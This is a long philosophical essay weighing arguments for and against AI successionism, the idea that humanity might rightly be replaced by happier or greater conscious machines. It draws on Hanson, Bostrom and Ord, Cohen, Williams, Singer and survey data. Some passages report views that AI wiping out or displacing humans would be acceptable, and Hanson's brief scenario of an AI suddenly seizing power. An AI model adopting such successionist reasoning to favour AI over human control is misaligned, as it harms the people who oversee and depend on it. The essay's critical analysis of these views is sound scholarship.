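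It can be consistent to reject both changes if enough value is lost in making them. Suppose a human world is worth 100 units, a machine world is worth 110, and a change in either direction loses 20 units along the way. Replacing the humans would then be a net loss of 10 units and replacing the machines a net loss of 30, so both would be mistakes. In general, the loss from changing can justify rejecting both changes only if it is larger than the difference in value between the two worlds.

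This defence weakens the objection, however, because the opponent no longer claims that the machine world would be worse, only that it would not be worth the trouble of getting there. The transition is also temporary, while the world that follows it might last for millions of years. If both worlds lasted a thousand times longer, replacing the humans would gain 10,000 units and still lose only about 20. Bostrom and Ord argue similarly that if children were cleverer, schools would have to rewrite their curricula once, but the children would benefit permanently.

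A double reversal for succession could begin with a disease that slowly reduces the human population from eight billion to one billion. People create seven billion conscious machines to keep their culture going. Centuries later, the disease is about to disappear. Land and energy can support only eight billion beings, so humans can return to their old numbers only if nobody replaces most of the machines as they wear out. Someone who would let the machines keep their place accepts a mostly machine world, and has to explain why creating the same world without the disease would have been worse. Someone who would give the space back to humans prefers them even though machines have been the majority for centuries, so status quo bias doesn't explain her view.

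One explanation for the first answer has no equivalent in the story of the poisoned water. People may have acquired duties to the machines by creating them, as parents do to their children. Parents who think it would have been wiser not to have a child are still bound to look after the one they have. Bostrom and Ord leave such duties aside because their tests are about how good the consequences are.

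### Strange descendants

Robin Hanson, the economist who counts AIs as descendants, argues from history in *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*. He assumes that human cultures can vary enormously, that they have changed at roughly the pace of technology and the economy over the last 100,000 years, and that this pace will probably increase more than fiftyfold in the next century or so. He concludes that even without AI, people will soon have descendants with very different values, who may be more powerful than they are and in conflict with them. If he is right, much of what people fear about AI would happen anyway. Hanson grants that a single AI that suddenly seized power would be less likely to respect the property of the humans it overtook, but he thinks such a sudden change is implausible. The remaining difference he considers is that AIs are made of metal instead of flesh, and he doubts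 that this can matter so much.

Hanson also thinks that most people would probably have voted against most past changes if they had understood what was coming, so if change has been good overall, that is partly because people could not foresee it. In Info-Tech's interview *AI Is Probably the End of Humanity (and Why That's OK)*, he describes how foragers replaced other primates, farmers replaced foragers, and industrial societies replaced farmers. He does not need the future to share his values, as long as it is large and its inhabitants find their lives about as meaningful as humans always have. But he says it would be "pretty bad" if AIs killed off humans. In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, the game designer Frank Lantz calls this view of the fear of AI extremely compelling and likens Hanson to a cheerful Nietzsche.

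If Hanson is right that people in the past would have voted against nearly every large change, good or bad, then their aversion did not track which changes were bad, and the aversion to posthuman or machine successors is weak evidence. But he is guessing how they would have voted. His two examples of informed resistance are nuclear energy and the genetic engineering of humans, and because people held both back, nobody knows what would have happened otherwise. People also quickly welcomed some very large changes, such as electric light and anaesthetics. And some people who recoiled from a change were right to, at least about what it would do to them, such as the foragers whom farmers drove off their land.

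The earlier transitions also let many people join the winning side. Hanson estimates in the Info-Tech interview that where farming spread, about half the farmers were newcomers and half were locals who had taken it up. A human can't become a machine in the same way unless uploading or merger would preserve her, and philosophers dispute whether either would.

The surveys give Hanson's diagnosis mixed support. Most Americans wanted to ban human-robot hybrids as well as smarter-than-human AI, but people were close to neutral about uploads, which are about as strange as descendants could be. Hanson also reports that most people who responded to him worried far more about AIs with different values than about humans with different values, and could not say much about why. One fairly obvious reason is that humans in every culture feel pain, form friendships and love their children, and nobody knows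 whether AIs would have anything similar.

Hanson's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023) goes further and argues that people who want to fight AIs because they are strange are making an evolutionary mistake. Humans evolved to fear strange and powerful rivals, but he thinks AIs are not rivals in this sense. He counts culture among people's "genes", since it too shapes how their descendants behave, and expects AIs to inherit humour, love, law and much else. Natural selection favours creatures that favour their descendants, even very different ones. He compares holding back AI to forbidding anyone to leave Earth in case space settlers one day became more powerful than those who stayed.

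Hanson's argument depends on a very broad meaning of "genes". If the word has its ordinary meaning, natural selection would not favour an animal that adopted infants at random from its whole species, however many it raised, because they would be no more likely than other infants to share its genes. Even if he is right about selection, an evolutionary mistake need not be a moral one. Using contraception is also an evolutionary mistake by his standard. A successionist also can't easily use the evolutionary debunking argument to dismiss the aversion as a product of evolution and then criticise it as an evolutionary mistake.

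In a reply to Hanson, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith accepts that people often mistake difference for danger, but argues that some differences are dangerous. It makes sense, for example, to fear a neighbour who likes murder. He thinks Hanson moves too quickly from predicting that companies will train AIs to fit into the human economy to concluding that AIs will have values like ours. But he takes seriously the possibility that human values may drift a long way even without AI. If present people would find their descendants' values horrifying even after careful reflection, Carlsmith says, that is a reason to worry about those descendants too, rather than to stop worrying about AI. He still shares Hanson's unease about one generation trying to control the values of the next, and does not claim to have resolved it.

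Hanson's side can ask whether we are glad that the ancient Greeks did not make our values more like theirs. Carlsmith thinks this is a poor test, because almost anyone is glad to have been created with their own values rather than different ones. Even beings who wanted to maximise suffering would be glad that nobody had interfered with the process that created them. He thinks a better test is whether the Greeks would be glad if they understood what had happened. Aristotle defended slavery, but perhaps someone could have convinced him that he was wrong, and then the change would have been an improvement by his own standards. Hanson can't rely on this answer, because he denies that reasoning explains much of how values change. If the Greeks would still be horrified after hearing all our arguments, their example gives us no reason to welcome successors who would horrify us.

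### Judging from before and after

People alive today would probably approve of the changes that produced them whether or not those changes were good, so their approval is weak evidence that earlier people who would have recoiled from us were mistaken. A better argument would appeal to improvements that earlier people could have recognised beforehand, such as fewer children dying. A successionist can cite happier lives in such an argument, but not values that only the successors would appreciate.

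People who judge a change before it happens have a different handicap, because they may not understand what they are judging. Bostrom and Ord imagine a tribe of Australopithecus, early relatives of humans, debating whether to raise their intelligence to the modern human level. The tribe could not have foreseen literature, humour or science, so its debate would have left out much of what made the change worthwhile.

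In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Conitzer considers a wider gap, between humans and ants. He imagines the memoirs of humans who are aligned with ants, meaning that they do what the ants would want by the ants' own concepts. In one memoir, the humans build bridges for the ants and spear anteaters but never develop science, so they can do nothing when a disease destroys the colonies. In another, they have spread across the galaxy solely to keep the ants safe, while the ants remain on Earth without knowing what a planet is. In a third, a council tries to work out what the ants would want if they understood physics, and decides that some of them would like to travel at close to the speed of light.

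Conitzer wants to show how hard it is to say what aligning a superintelligent AI with human wishes would mean. But many readers will feel that the humans in his story are wasted on the ants, and may conclude that superintelligent machines would be wasted on us. Conitzer expects this reaction and says he will argue "neither for nor against" giving such machines their freedom. He thinks the analogy may break down here. He also warns that readers may misjudge the situation of the humans in the story, who stand for machines, because of their special concern for other humans.

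The story therefore can't show that humans should make way. It does give people a reason to be less sure of any verdict, averse or enthusiastic, on minds far beyond their own. If humans can't understand some of what is good in the successors' lives, they may also be unable to understand some of what is bad.

In a footnote, Conitzer supposes that there are objective moral truths and that the right thing to do is to let humanity gradually go extinct and fill the universe with a society of a particular kind of lizard. He asks whether people would be willing to let this happen, and whether they can be sure that it isn't the right thing to do, but he leaves both questions open. A person could believe that it was right and still refuse to let it happen.

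John Stuart Mill thought that the best judges of two pleasures were people who had experienced both. By that standard, the best judge of succession might be someone who had lived first as a human and then as an upload. But if uploading had altered her values, her approval of it would rest partly on values that uploading had given her.

### Keeping what already exists

A parable from the online debate over successionism suggests why someone might reasonably refuse an apparent improvement. A visitor tells a person walking in a forest that plastic plants and mechanical birds could be greener and more tuneful than the real ones. Whatever she says she likes about the forest, he offers her more of it, until he has designed something "forestier" than any forest. When she still prefers the real one, he calls her backward. The parable is meant to warn that a list of something's good features may leave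 out much of what people value in it. Successors designed to have more happiness or intelligence might likewise lack much of what people value in humanity.

Some readers commented that a plastic forest would obviously be worse, and that the visitor had not tried very hard to imagine a better one. One described a forest of giant redwoods with natural handholds and walkways between the branches, where peaches and walnuts grew, fireflies lit the paths at night, the bears never attacked anyone and there were no ticks. The commenter would be delighted to see such a forest, but not in place of every other forest on Earth.

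People who would welcome this forest are not opposed to change as such. But the better forest is still made of living trees, so it resembles an improved humanity more than a civilisation of machines. The commenter also describes it as requiring no sacrifice. If it could grow only where an ancient forest now stands, many people would hesitate to cut down the old trees, even if they agreed the new forest would be better.

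The political philosopher G. A. Cohen defended that hesitation in "Rescuing Conservatism". He argued that people have reason to keep existing things of value even when they could replace them with something more valuable. In his view, a person who would always make the exchange cares about how much value the world contains but not about the particular things that have it. Cohen, a socialist, thought that injustice has no value worth preserving and that a large enough improvement can outweigh the reason to keep what exists.

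The philosopher Jacob Nebel argued in 2015 that if this conservatism about value is correct, some of the preferences that economists and philosophers dismiss as status quo bias are rational. An opponent of succession could then reject replacement in both directions without appealing to the burdens of the transition. She could believe that a human world is worth 100 units and a machine world 110, and still refuse to give up the existing human world for the extra 10. If the machines had been there first, she would have had the same kind of reason to keep them.

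Bostrom and Ord partly anticipate this defence. They describe an experiment in which researchers randomly gave students either a mug or a bar of chocolate, then offered to swap. About half the students should have preferred the other gift, but about 90 percent kept what they had. Bostrom and Ord allow that the students may have become fond of their gifts, which need not be irrational. But they think fondness is no excuse in ethics, where people have to judge what is good and not just report what they like. Cohen, however, thinks the value of an existing thing gives people a reason to keep it whether or not they have grown attached to it.

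It is less clear what voluntary replacement would destroy. Even without machines, everyone now alive will die and other people will take their places. If replacement destroys something that already exists, that thing must outlast individuals, like the species, a family line, a language or a tradition. Machines developed within human culture might keep some of these going. Cohen's view could therefore support a milder objection to successors who inherited that culture than to equally happy ones who had no connection to it.

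On Cohen's view, the aversion might be reliable evidence about what people have reason to do, rather than about which world would be better. People could have reason not to replace humanity even if the world that followed would be better. Someone could avoid this distinction by saying that a world's value depends partly on its history, a possibility that Bostrom and Ord mention in a footnote. A world of happy machines that had replaced humanity would then be worse than an identical one on a planet where humans had never lived.

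Conservatism about value would not excuse every preference for the status quo, since there is nothing precious about an unreliable electricity supply. To find out whether the aversion depends on attachment to the status quo or on Cohen's reason for keeping existing things, one could ask people to imagine a ship that can carry either human settlers or happier conscious machines to an empty planet. Life on Earth will go on as before in both cases, so nothing valuable that already exists will be lost. If someone still thinks the planet would be better with the less happy humans on it, neither explanation accounts for her judgement. It must rest on something she values about humans themselves, or on doubts about the machines.

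## Whether the aversion is a prejudice in favour of our own species

Someone who would rather send less happy humans than happier machines to an empty planet is not trying to preserve anything that already exists. Successionists can still accuse her of speciesism, which means giving a being more or less moral weight merely because of its species. According to Hear This Idea's *Peter Singer on Speciesism, Lockdown Ethics, and Controversial Ideas*, the animal rights advocate Richard Ryder coined the word and Singer popularised it in his 1975 book *Animal Liberation*.

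### The charge

Singer argues by analogy with racism and sexism. A racist gives less weight to some people's pain because of their skin colour, although skin colour doesn't affect how much pain hurts. Species doesn't affect it either, so people who reject racism for this reason should also stop discounting the pain of animals. The same reasoning would apply to a machine that could suffer. Shiller draws on this analogy when he compares attachment to humanity with bias in favour of one's own race or sex.

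Page made the charge against Musk in person. On 28 April 2026, Musk testified in a federal court in Oakland, California, where he was suing OpenAI for betraying its founding mission as a non-profit. He told the jury that Page had called him a "specieist" in 2015, as Roytburg reports in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (2026), and that OpenAI existed because of it. According to Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections*, Musk also said he had asked what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and Page had answered that this would be fine as long as AI survived.

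Musk had an interest in telling the story this way, because his lawsuit presented him as a founder who wanted to protect humanity. But the physicist Max Tegmark, who heard Musk and Page argue, also reported the accusation in his 2017 book *Life 3.0*. In his version, Page objected to treating some forms of life as inferior because they were made of silicon rather than carbon.

Tegmark's version fits Singer's definition better than Musk's does. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) explains the insult as meaning that Musk cared more about the human species than about a potentially sentient AI. But someone who gave humans and conscious machines equal weight would still be appalled if AI killed eight billion people, so the charge of speciesism is only interesting when nobody is killed or coerced.

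Rejecting speciesism does not commit anyone to replacing humans with machines. It implies that a machine's happiness counts as much as a human's, but not that people have a duty to create happy machines. A successionist needs a further principle to establish that duty, such as Shiller's claim that people should greatly benefit future generations when they can do so with little sacrifice.

It also isn't obvious that a speciesist must be prejudiced. The philosopher Shelly Kagan denies it, and *Speciesism, Prejudice, and Epistemic Peer Disagreement* defends his conclusion with a different argument, noting that many philosophers found his deeply unsatisfactory. Kagan argued that many people intuit, on reflection, that human interests count for more. Singer also relies on an intuition, that suffering matters whoever suffers. If an intuition can support his view, it is hard to see why one can't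 support theirs. Kagan isn't a speciesist himself. He suspects that most people really care about persons, since few would count Superman's interests for less because he comes from another planet.

Kagan's argument does little to settle the dispute about the aversion. If the intuition that humans matter more is good evidence, then a person who trusts it is not prejudiced. Calling the intuition a prejudice assumes that it is bad evidence, which successionists have to show separately.

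### Williams and the human point of view

Bernard Williams's *The Human Prejudice* (2008), the best-known defence of favouring humans, does not claim that humans are objectively more important. It discusses the old belief that humans have a definite importance in the scheme of things. Renaissance humanists thought this importance was high, and Luther thought humans were wretched but still a central concern of God. Williams thinks the belief is dead or dying. He adds that people who feel insignificant because the universe is so large still partly hold it, since they think humanity has failed a test of cosmic importance that, in his view, does not exist.

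If there is no cosmic point of view, humans can be important only to creatures that care about things, and they are important to one another. According to the University of Oregon's notice for his lecture *The Human Prejudice*, Williams said that critics who call favouring humans a prejudice are trying to "project human attitudes onto the universe".

To critics who may still want a reason for the preference, Williams replies that "it's a human being" already is one. When people hear that human beings are in a burning building, they send help without asking how intelligent or self-aware the victims are. Racists and sexists, by contrast, rarely thought that merely citing race or sex was enough. Once they had to justify themselves, they made false claims about the intelligence or character of the people they oppressed. Williams concedes that favouring humans could still be a prejudice despite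 this difference, and that a critic could take the lack of further reasons as a sign of how deep the prejudice goes.

Williams then asks what the critics would put in its place. Singer thinks that killing a person is especially serious because of capacities such as self-awareness and rationality. Williams asks why those capacities should matter morally if being human does not. People value them, but people also value human beings. If the critics answer that it's simply better for the world to contain self-aware creatures, Williams thinks they have returned to the idea of cosmic importance.

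Many utilitarians appeal to an ideal observer, an imaginary judge who knows about all suffering everywhere and cares about all of it equally. Williams thinks that taking on every creature's suffering at once, even for a few seconds, would be an unendurable nightmare, and that anyone who acted on it would destroy the planet. He still thinks people should extend their sympathy to animals, but because such sympathy is part of being humane, not because a judge outside human life demands it.

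The essay ends with two stories about visitors from space. In the first, they are benevolent but unforgettably disgusting, and they want to live with humans and make the world more disgusting. In the second, they are pleasant, fair-minded and much better than humans at running peaceful societies. They have learned that strong attachment to one's own species or culture causes instability, so they will painlessly remove human prejudices and some cultural peculiarities. Some people would collaborate on principle, while others would resist under a slogan such as "Defend humanity". Williams says the resisters would be appealing to loyalty to their species, an ethical idea people already use when they help someone because he is human.

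Finally, Williams supposes that the visitors know human history well and conclude that things will never improve in this part of the universe until humans are gone. He doesn't say they would be right, but people who think morality consists of principles that any rational being could share might have to agree with them. If these people hesitated, they couldn't be sure their reluctance wasn't another self-serving prejudice. Williams thinks the only question left at that point is "Which side are you on?"

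Williams's argument helps opponents of succession less than it seems to. If there is no point of view from which a human future is better than a machine one, the aversion can't be evidence that a human future is better. His argument does give humans a reason to be loyal to their own species, but it would also give the alien visitors in his thought experiment a reason to be loyal to theirs.

The question about sides also assumes that there are two sides. In the voluntary case, the successors do not exist until humans decide to make them, so there is no rival group to resist. The people who want to make them are also human. Faggella and Sutton could say they act from a human love of consciousness or intelligence. Williams could call them disloyal, but he could not say that they are wrong by some cosmic standard.

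### Singer and Savulescu reply

In *A Sensible Speciesism?*, Grau (2016) defends Williams against objections from Singer and Savulescu. Both object that Williams's ideal observer notices only suffering, whereas most utilitarians also count happiness. Singer says that only an extreme pessimist would expect an observer who counted both to want to destroy the planet. Grau answers that the amount of happiness doesn't matter, because anyone who truly felt all that suffering would be too tormented for the pleasures to console them. He compares this to Ivan's challenge in *The Brothers Karamazov*, where Alyosha refuses to build a happy world on the torture of one small child.

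But Grau's answer shows at most that such a judge would go mad, not that the judge's priorities would be wrong. A doctor who felt all her patients' pain would also be unable to work, but she could still consider their pain equally important.

Singer answers the question about sides by saying that people should reject the tribal instinct to stand by their own country, race or species whether it is right or wrong, and should take the side that does what is right. He thinks it far-fetched that a fair and well-informed judge could find no alternative to removing humanity. But if there really were none, and leaving humanity in place would lead to much greater injustice and misery, he would accept the verdict.

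Savulescu applies the argument to enhanced humans and posthumans. He thinks that personhood is what matters and that it comes in degrees, so beings with greater mental powers could have a stronger right to live than we have. In a passage that Grau quotes, he allows that there could be a case for choosing beings with far better lives over the continuation of humanity. But he also thinks a human could justifiably fight a posthuman who tried to kill her for the sake of a better world, because self-interest gives her a separate reason to do so. Grau objects that this doesn't answer Williams's question, which was whether resistance could be morally justified. Self-interest would also do little to justify resistance in the voluntary case, where nobody living is under attack.

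Savulescu also argues that species membership is arbitrary, because it depends on facts such as chromosomes and who can interbreed. If scientists discovered that half the people on Earth had always been made of silicon, he thinks, few of their friends would care. He concludes that being human in the biological sense isn't what people value. Grau agrees that few would care but doesn't accept the conclusion. He thinks the idea of a human being that people rely on in ethics is older than genetics and doesn't depend on it, and that the people made of silicon would count as human.

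This is a plausible defence of Williams, but it weakens the case against succession. If silicon neighbours can be human in the relevant sense because they have always shared human life, then perhaps uploads could be too, and even machines that had grown up among people. Loyalty to humanity would then exclude only successors that had not shared human life. Patrone's *In Defense of the 'Human Prejudice'* (2013) also defends Williams against Savulescu and tries to explain why Williams's position looks so misguided to transhumanists, who favour the enhancement of human beings.

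### Loyalty to a species and loyalty to a race

Suppose a country's people choose to have few children, and happier immigrants of another race gradually take their place. Someone who thinks the country is worse off only because of the newcomers' race is being racist. An opponent of machine successors has to explain how her judgement differs from that one.

Someone defending the aversion could start from ordinary partiality, which means giving extra weight to people with whom one has a special relation. In *Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement*, Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2016) imagine a man who has time to save either two strangers drowning on one side of a pier or his brother on the other. Many people think he may save his brother. But if the third person were a stranger of the man's own race, their shared race would not justify the same choice. Partiality seems to be justified only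 when the relation is valuable in some way, so the defender needs to explain what is valuable about sharing a species with billions of strangers.

Part of Williams's answer is that women and oppressed races could speak for themselves, so a man who thought the only question was how "we" should treat "them" was already prejudiced. Animals can't demand a justification, so humans will always have to decide on their behalf. This is a real difference between racism and speciesism towards animals, but it would disappear with intelligent successors, who could speak for themselves. Williams says that visitors who could argue back would raise an altogether new sort of question.

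Another possible answer is shared history. Pugh and colleagues develop it from Cohen's defence of keeping existing things, whether they are valuable in themselves or matter because of their relation to us. A family may keep a shabby dining table because a dead relative built it or because of the conversations they had around it. Humans might similarly value their common nature as the product of a long shared history. But races and nations have histories too, so this doesn't explain why only loyalty to the species is respectable.

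Power may explain some of the difference. Williams observes that many people disapprove of group loyalty in dominant groups but approve of it, up to a point, in subordinate ones, though he leaves open why. Humans currently have complete power over machines, so if conscious machines existed today, human solidarity against them would look like loyalty within a dominant group. After machines took control, it would look more like loyalty within a subordinate one.

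The opponent could also say that race hardly matters because all human groups have so much in common, whereas machines might not love, grieve or laugh. That would be a good reason to prefer human newcomers, but it would not apply to machines that did love and grieve. If she still judged a world of such machines to be worse, citing I.Q. tests or chromosomes would not justify her judgement, which would look much like the racist's.

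### A reason to resist that is not evidence

The opponent can avoid that comparison by claiming only that humans are permitted to prefer their own kind, not that the machines' world would be worse.

In his 2010 book *Humanity's End*, the philosopher Nicholas Agar defends species-relativism, the view that members of one species can rightly value experiences and ways of living that have no value for members of another. He accepts moderate enhancement, which keeps people within the normal human range, but rejects enhancement that would take them far beyond it. On his view, a posthuman can be right to love her life, and a human can still be right to refuse to exchange her own life for it.

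Nina Panickssery's essay against successionism likens preferring humans to AI successors to preferring one's own family. She grants that a definition of moral value that required biological humans would be hard to justify. In a reply to readers, she adds that she prefers her family to other people's, but that it would be odd to tell them to prefer hers too. She expects most people to oppose replacement because they share her preference for humans, not because an impartial judge would endorse it.

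So understood, the aversion has a likelihood ratio close to one, because people would prefer their own kind whichever future was better.

People may not know whether their own aversion comes from partiality to humans. They could test this by imagining a distant planet whose inhabitants, neither human nor machine, freely decide to have no more children and to leave their world to happier conscious machines they have built. Humans belong to neither group. If this succession doesn't trouble someone, her aversion to the human case is probably partiality. If it still seems a loss to her, partiality to humans can't be the explanation, and she may have an intuition about value.

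One of Panickssery's readers objected that a preference can be biologically ingrained without deserving respect. He said he had an ingrained wish to hurt people who opposed him, and worked hard to suppress it. Another reader answered that some drives interfere with a person's other aims, but that people can keep others without giving anything up. The first reader replied that anyone who prefers humans and also wants as much joy in the world as possible does have to give something up.

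Preferring humans would sacrifice a great deal of happiness if Shiller is right about how efficiently machines could live. Suppose, to use invented figures, that the resources that sustain one human could sustain a hundred machines, each twice as happy. Someone who prefers the human would have to give human happiness more than 200 times the weight of machine happiness. Few people would let 200 strangers drown to save a brother, let alone to save someone whose only connection with them was being human.

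Unlike people who drown, however, machines that nobody builds lose nothing. Agar uses this point in discussing greatly enhanced beings, who he worries might have a higher moral status than ours and might even be entitled to sacrifice us for their own ends. He suggests thinking of them as especially needy beings, whose needs would take precedence over ours once they existed. He says that people have no obligation to create such beings and can avoid having to meet their needs by not doing so.

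Parents seem to reason similarly. A couple may have a child of their own without first asking whether the money could help another couple have a happier one, and nobody accuses them of wronging the other couple's child who was never born.

An opponent of succession can argue that machines lose nothing by never existing, but neither do the future humans who would live in their place. She therefore has to rest her case on what living people want for their families and their species. Shiller would also point to the coal policy, which seems wrong even though the happier people who would have lived without it are never born. If the opponent thinks a generation should avoid leaving a miserable world to whoever comes next, she can't dismiss the happier machines merely because they don't exist yet.

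Partiality probably permits people to have human children, and perhaps to want there always to be humans. It is much less clear that partiality permits them to keep every planet for humans, since preferring one's own family doesn't entitle anyone to all the land. Similarly, Pugh and colleagues think that partiality for humanity, even if defensible, can at most set limits on enhancement.

### Machines as children

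Panickssery has no objection to the way apes evolved into humans, and she would accept further improvement if it were extremely gradual and each generation endorsed the next. She rejects something more like a story in which chimpanzees raise llamas for meat, and the llamas become clever and good, peacefully sterilise the chimpanzees and take over the planet. The llamas may be just as admirable as humans, but they are not the chimpanzees' descendants.

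Advocates of machine successors reply that the machines would be our descendants. Moravec expected them to work for us for a time and then seek their own fortunes, as grown children do, while we, their aged parents, quietly faded away. Minsky thought the robots who inherited the earth would carry on the long struggle of evolution, and that our job was to see that it did not end in meaningless waste. Critics of AI also compare it to a child. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Musk testified that AI was like a very smart child, whose parents cannot control it once it grows up but can teach it to be honest and good.

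If the comparison with children holds, partiality no longer counts against succession, because people would be partial to the machines too. Parents don't have to share genes with their children. A reader of Alexander's essay on whether the future should be human asked others whether they would care about the future of an adopted child, and then about the future of a child they had built from electronic components. Anyone who says yes to the first and no to the second needs a reason other than ancestry. Parents may come to love an adopted child by bringing her up, and perhaps people could come to love a machine in the same way.

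The comparison with children fits less well in other respects. Parents don't love a child because she is cleverer or happier than they are, and they wouldn't give their home to a neighbour's child for those reasons. Yet the usual case for machine successors is that they would be better than us. Advocates who make that case are asking people to set aside the partiality that parents show, and the quality of the machines' minds would be irrelevant if they appealed to parental love instead.

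Children also inherit the world without displacing anyone. Their parents would have died anyway, and other families' children inherit it alongside them. Machine successors made by a few companies would replace everybody's children, and someone who had no part in making them could reasonably say that they did not count as her descendants.

Sutton's question about a button that turns a child off is most persuasive when the child already exists and her parents have duties to her. But no one has a duty to have children, and many people choose not to. Even loving parents may call the police if their grown son is about to kill someone, so the comparison gives Sutton no reason to be at peace with AIs that decide to wipe out humanity.

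### What the successors would be like

Alexander answers Page that whether replacement is acceptable depends on what the AIs would be like. He asks whether they would be conscious, whether they would be separate individuals, and whether they would have anything like art, philosophy and curiosity. Some of these traits might appear in any intelligent machine, since even one with a dull goal would have reason to study physics. Music might not, because it could be an accident of how human brains developed. He also doubts that humans and AIs will merge by default, as some people hope they will.

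These conditions are not speciesist in Singer's sense, because a machine could meet them and being human is not enough to meet them. One reader thought they were still too demanding. If the successors felt great joy, he asked, why should it matter whether it came from anything we would recognise as art? He compared this to thinking less of someone for enjoying genre novels rather than great literature. Another reader replied that joy is only a sign that a life is going well, and that filling the universe with joy would miss the good lives it is supposed to indicate. Williams would presumably have accepted that the interest in art is a human concern, and thought it no worse for being one.

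Alexander admits that some resistance would remain even if the AIs met every condition. He imagines an alien fleet coming to kill humanity and take the Earth, and feels that people could fight it no matter how conscious, individual and artistic the aliens were. A reader objected that such feelings evolved for recurring conflicts, in which a reputation for fighting back deters the next attacker. Humanity's replacement would happen only once, so there would be no later attacker to deter.

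But people can believe that they may defend themselves against murderers without thinking about deterrence or ranking humans above aliens. The story would be more relevant to voluntary replacement if the aliens were harmless and asked only to have the Earth after the last humans had chosen to have no children. If the aliens met all of Alexander's conditions, it is hard to see why an impartial person would object to them.

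## Whether the advocates' own intuitions are more reliable

An impartial person might have nothing against Alexander's aliens and still see no reason to prefer them to humans. To become a successionist, she would also need some beliefs about what makes a world better. Most arguments for succession take at least one of these for granted:

- A happy life adds value to the world, whoever lives it.
- What a mind is made of has no moral importance.
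- Greater minds, or minds with greater capacities, matter more.

These are intuitions too, so a successionist who tells people to distrust their aversion has to explain why she trusts them.

Advocates do not all rely on the same intuitions. Utilitarians, who think people should bring about as much well-being as possible, mainly need the first two. Accelerationists want to maximise intelligence, complexity and energy use, according to AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), an opinion piece hostile to both groups, so they need the third. The piece cites Critch's guesses, which are not survey results, that about 10 percent of AI professionals would accept human extinction because AIs would be morally superior, and about 5 percent because AIs would be fitter to survive.

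### Happy lives

Philosophers disagree about whether creating happy people makes the world better. Jan Narveson wrote in 1973 that we favour making people happy but are neutral about making happy people. In *Population ethical intuitions*, Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022) tested whether Americans share this neutrality. In one experiment, 157 people imagined adding one person to a world of a million people whose lives were neither good nor bad, and rated how much better or worse the world would be on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant equally good. The average rating was 5.1 if the new person was extremely happy and 3.1 if she was extremely unhappy. In another, with 369 people, adding a happy person scored 5.6 when the world was empty and 4.7 when it held ten billion people.

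Most people therefore seem to agree with the successionist that new happy lives are good, but their preference for more lives weakened as the numbers grew. In a further experiment, 402 people chose between two happy civilisations, one ten times as large as the other. The researchers told them that neither would run short of resources or space. Participants preferred 10,000 people to 1,000, and slightly preferred ten million to one million, but they slightly preferred one billion to ten billion. These answers give little support to advocates who argue that trillions of digital minds would contain far more happiness than humanity ever could.

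Participants also cared about average happiness. They tended to prefer 1,000 extremely happy people to the same 1,000 plus another 1,000 who were only mildly happy, though less strongly when the researchers asked them to reflect. That preference fits Shiller's argument better, because replacing humans with happier machines raises the average even if the population stays the same size.

The same preference led participants to a conclusion that most philosophers reject. When they compared two miserable civilisations, they tended to prefer the one with 1,000 extra people in terrible suffering, because those people suffered slightly less than the rest and so raised the average. But when Caviola and colleagues asked in general terms whether it was good or bad for such people to come into existence, participants on average said it was bad. About a third of those who judged unhappy civilisations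 gave conflicting answers. If a small change in the question can reverse people's answers, their intuitions about populations are not very reliable evidence for either side.

All the lives in these experiments were also human, and the new people didn't replace anyone. A person who would welcome one more happy human to an empty planet might feel differently about a machine, especially if she doubted that it felt anything.

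### What a mind is made of and what it can do

The claim that a mind's material does not matter combines two claims. The first is factual: silicon can support the same experiences as neurons. The second is that if two beings have the same experiences, their material makes no difference to how much those experiences matter. The second claim is more secure. If a surgeon told a man that one of his neurons had always been made of silicon, the man would have no reason to think his headaches mattered less. The robot experiments suggest that many people connect value with biology, but those participants also doubted that the robots had minds.

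The belief that greater minds matter more is much less secure. Faggella expresses it with the word "potentia", Latin for power, which he takes from the philosopher Spinoza. He means all the abilities by which living things survive and act, from claws and eyesight to language and reason, including some that no human can yet imagine. A worthy successor would have far more of it than we do. He thinks human happiness and love are slight compared with what such minds could experience. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* quotes him on AI "above man as man is above rodents".

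This comparison is persuasive because most people think a human matters more than a mouse. If that is because humans have greater capacities, then a being with far greater capacities than ours should matter more than we do. But people who accept this ranking don't usually extend it to differences among humans. Few people think a brilliant physicist's life is worth two ordinary lives. Perhaps some capacities, such as the ability to plan a life and care about other people, give a being full moral standing, and further increases add nothing. That view explains the judgement about mice just as well, but it implies that more capable successors wouldn't matter more than humans.

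Humans judge that they matter more than mice, and this judgement favours their own species. If advocates who accuse their opponents of speciesism distrust such judgements, they should hesitate before basing a scale of value on this one and extending it upwards to posthumans or machines.

One critic of successionism tests Faggella's theory on love, which is more familiar than posthuman minds. In an essay on AI partners, Faggella hopes they will serve men as muses, helping them concentrate and work harder. The critic thinks a theory that misses so much of what is good about love should not decide the future of the universe. But Faggella could be wrong about love and still be right about potentia. A more sympathetic reader thinks he is asking what kind of process should shape the future, and takes potentia to mean open-ended growth of life that respects individuals. On that reading, humans could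 keep taking part, so potentia would no longer be a reason to replace them.

### Impartial benevolence and evolution

Successionists would have a strong answer if they could show that evolution discredits the preference for humans but not concern for every being's happiness. Singer and the philosopher Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek made an argument of this kind in a 2012 article. They defend a principle they find in the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, that each individual's good matters as much as anyone else's. Natural selection explains family loyalty much more easily than equal concern for strangers, because a parent who fed strangers as readily as her own children would leave fewer descendants.

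De Lazari-Radek and Singer think the principle of impartial benevolence comes from reason. Reason evolved because it helped people survive, but people could then also use it for things that did not, such as advanced mathematics. In their view, recognising that other people's good matters as much as one's own is another example. They say a moral intuition is most trustworthy when it meets three conditions: a person still finds it self-evident after careful reflection, other careful thinkers agree independently, and no process unconnected with the truth plausibly explains why people have it. They conclude that impartial benevolence meets all three, while partiality fails the last.

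Kahane replied in 2014 that this argument is self-defeating. Under impartial benevolence, people should promote everyone's good equally, but they also need to know what is good, and the belief that suffering is bad is as easy to debunk as parental love. An argument strong enough to discredit partiality would therefore leave people with no justified belief about what good to promote. Kahane advises utilitarians to stop using evolutionary debunking altogether.

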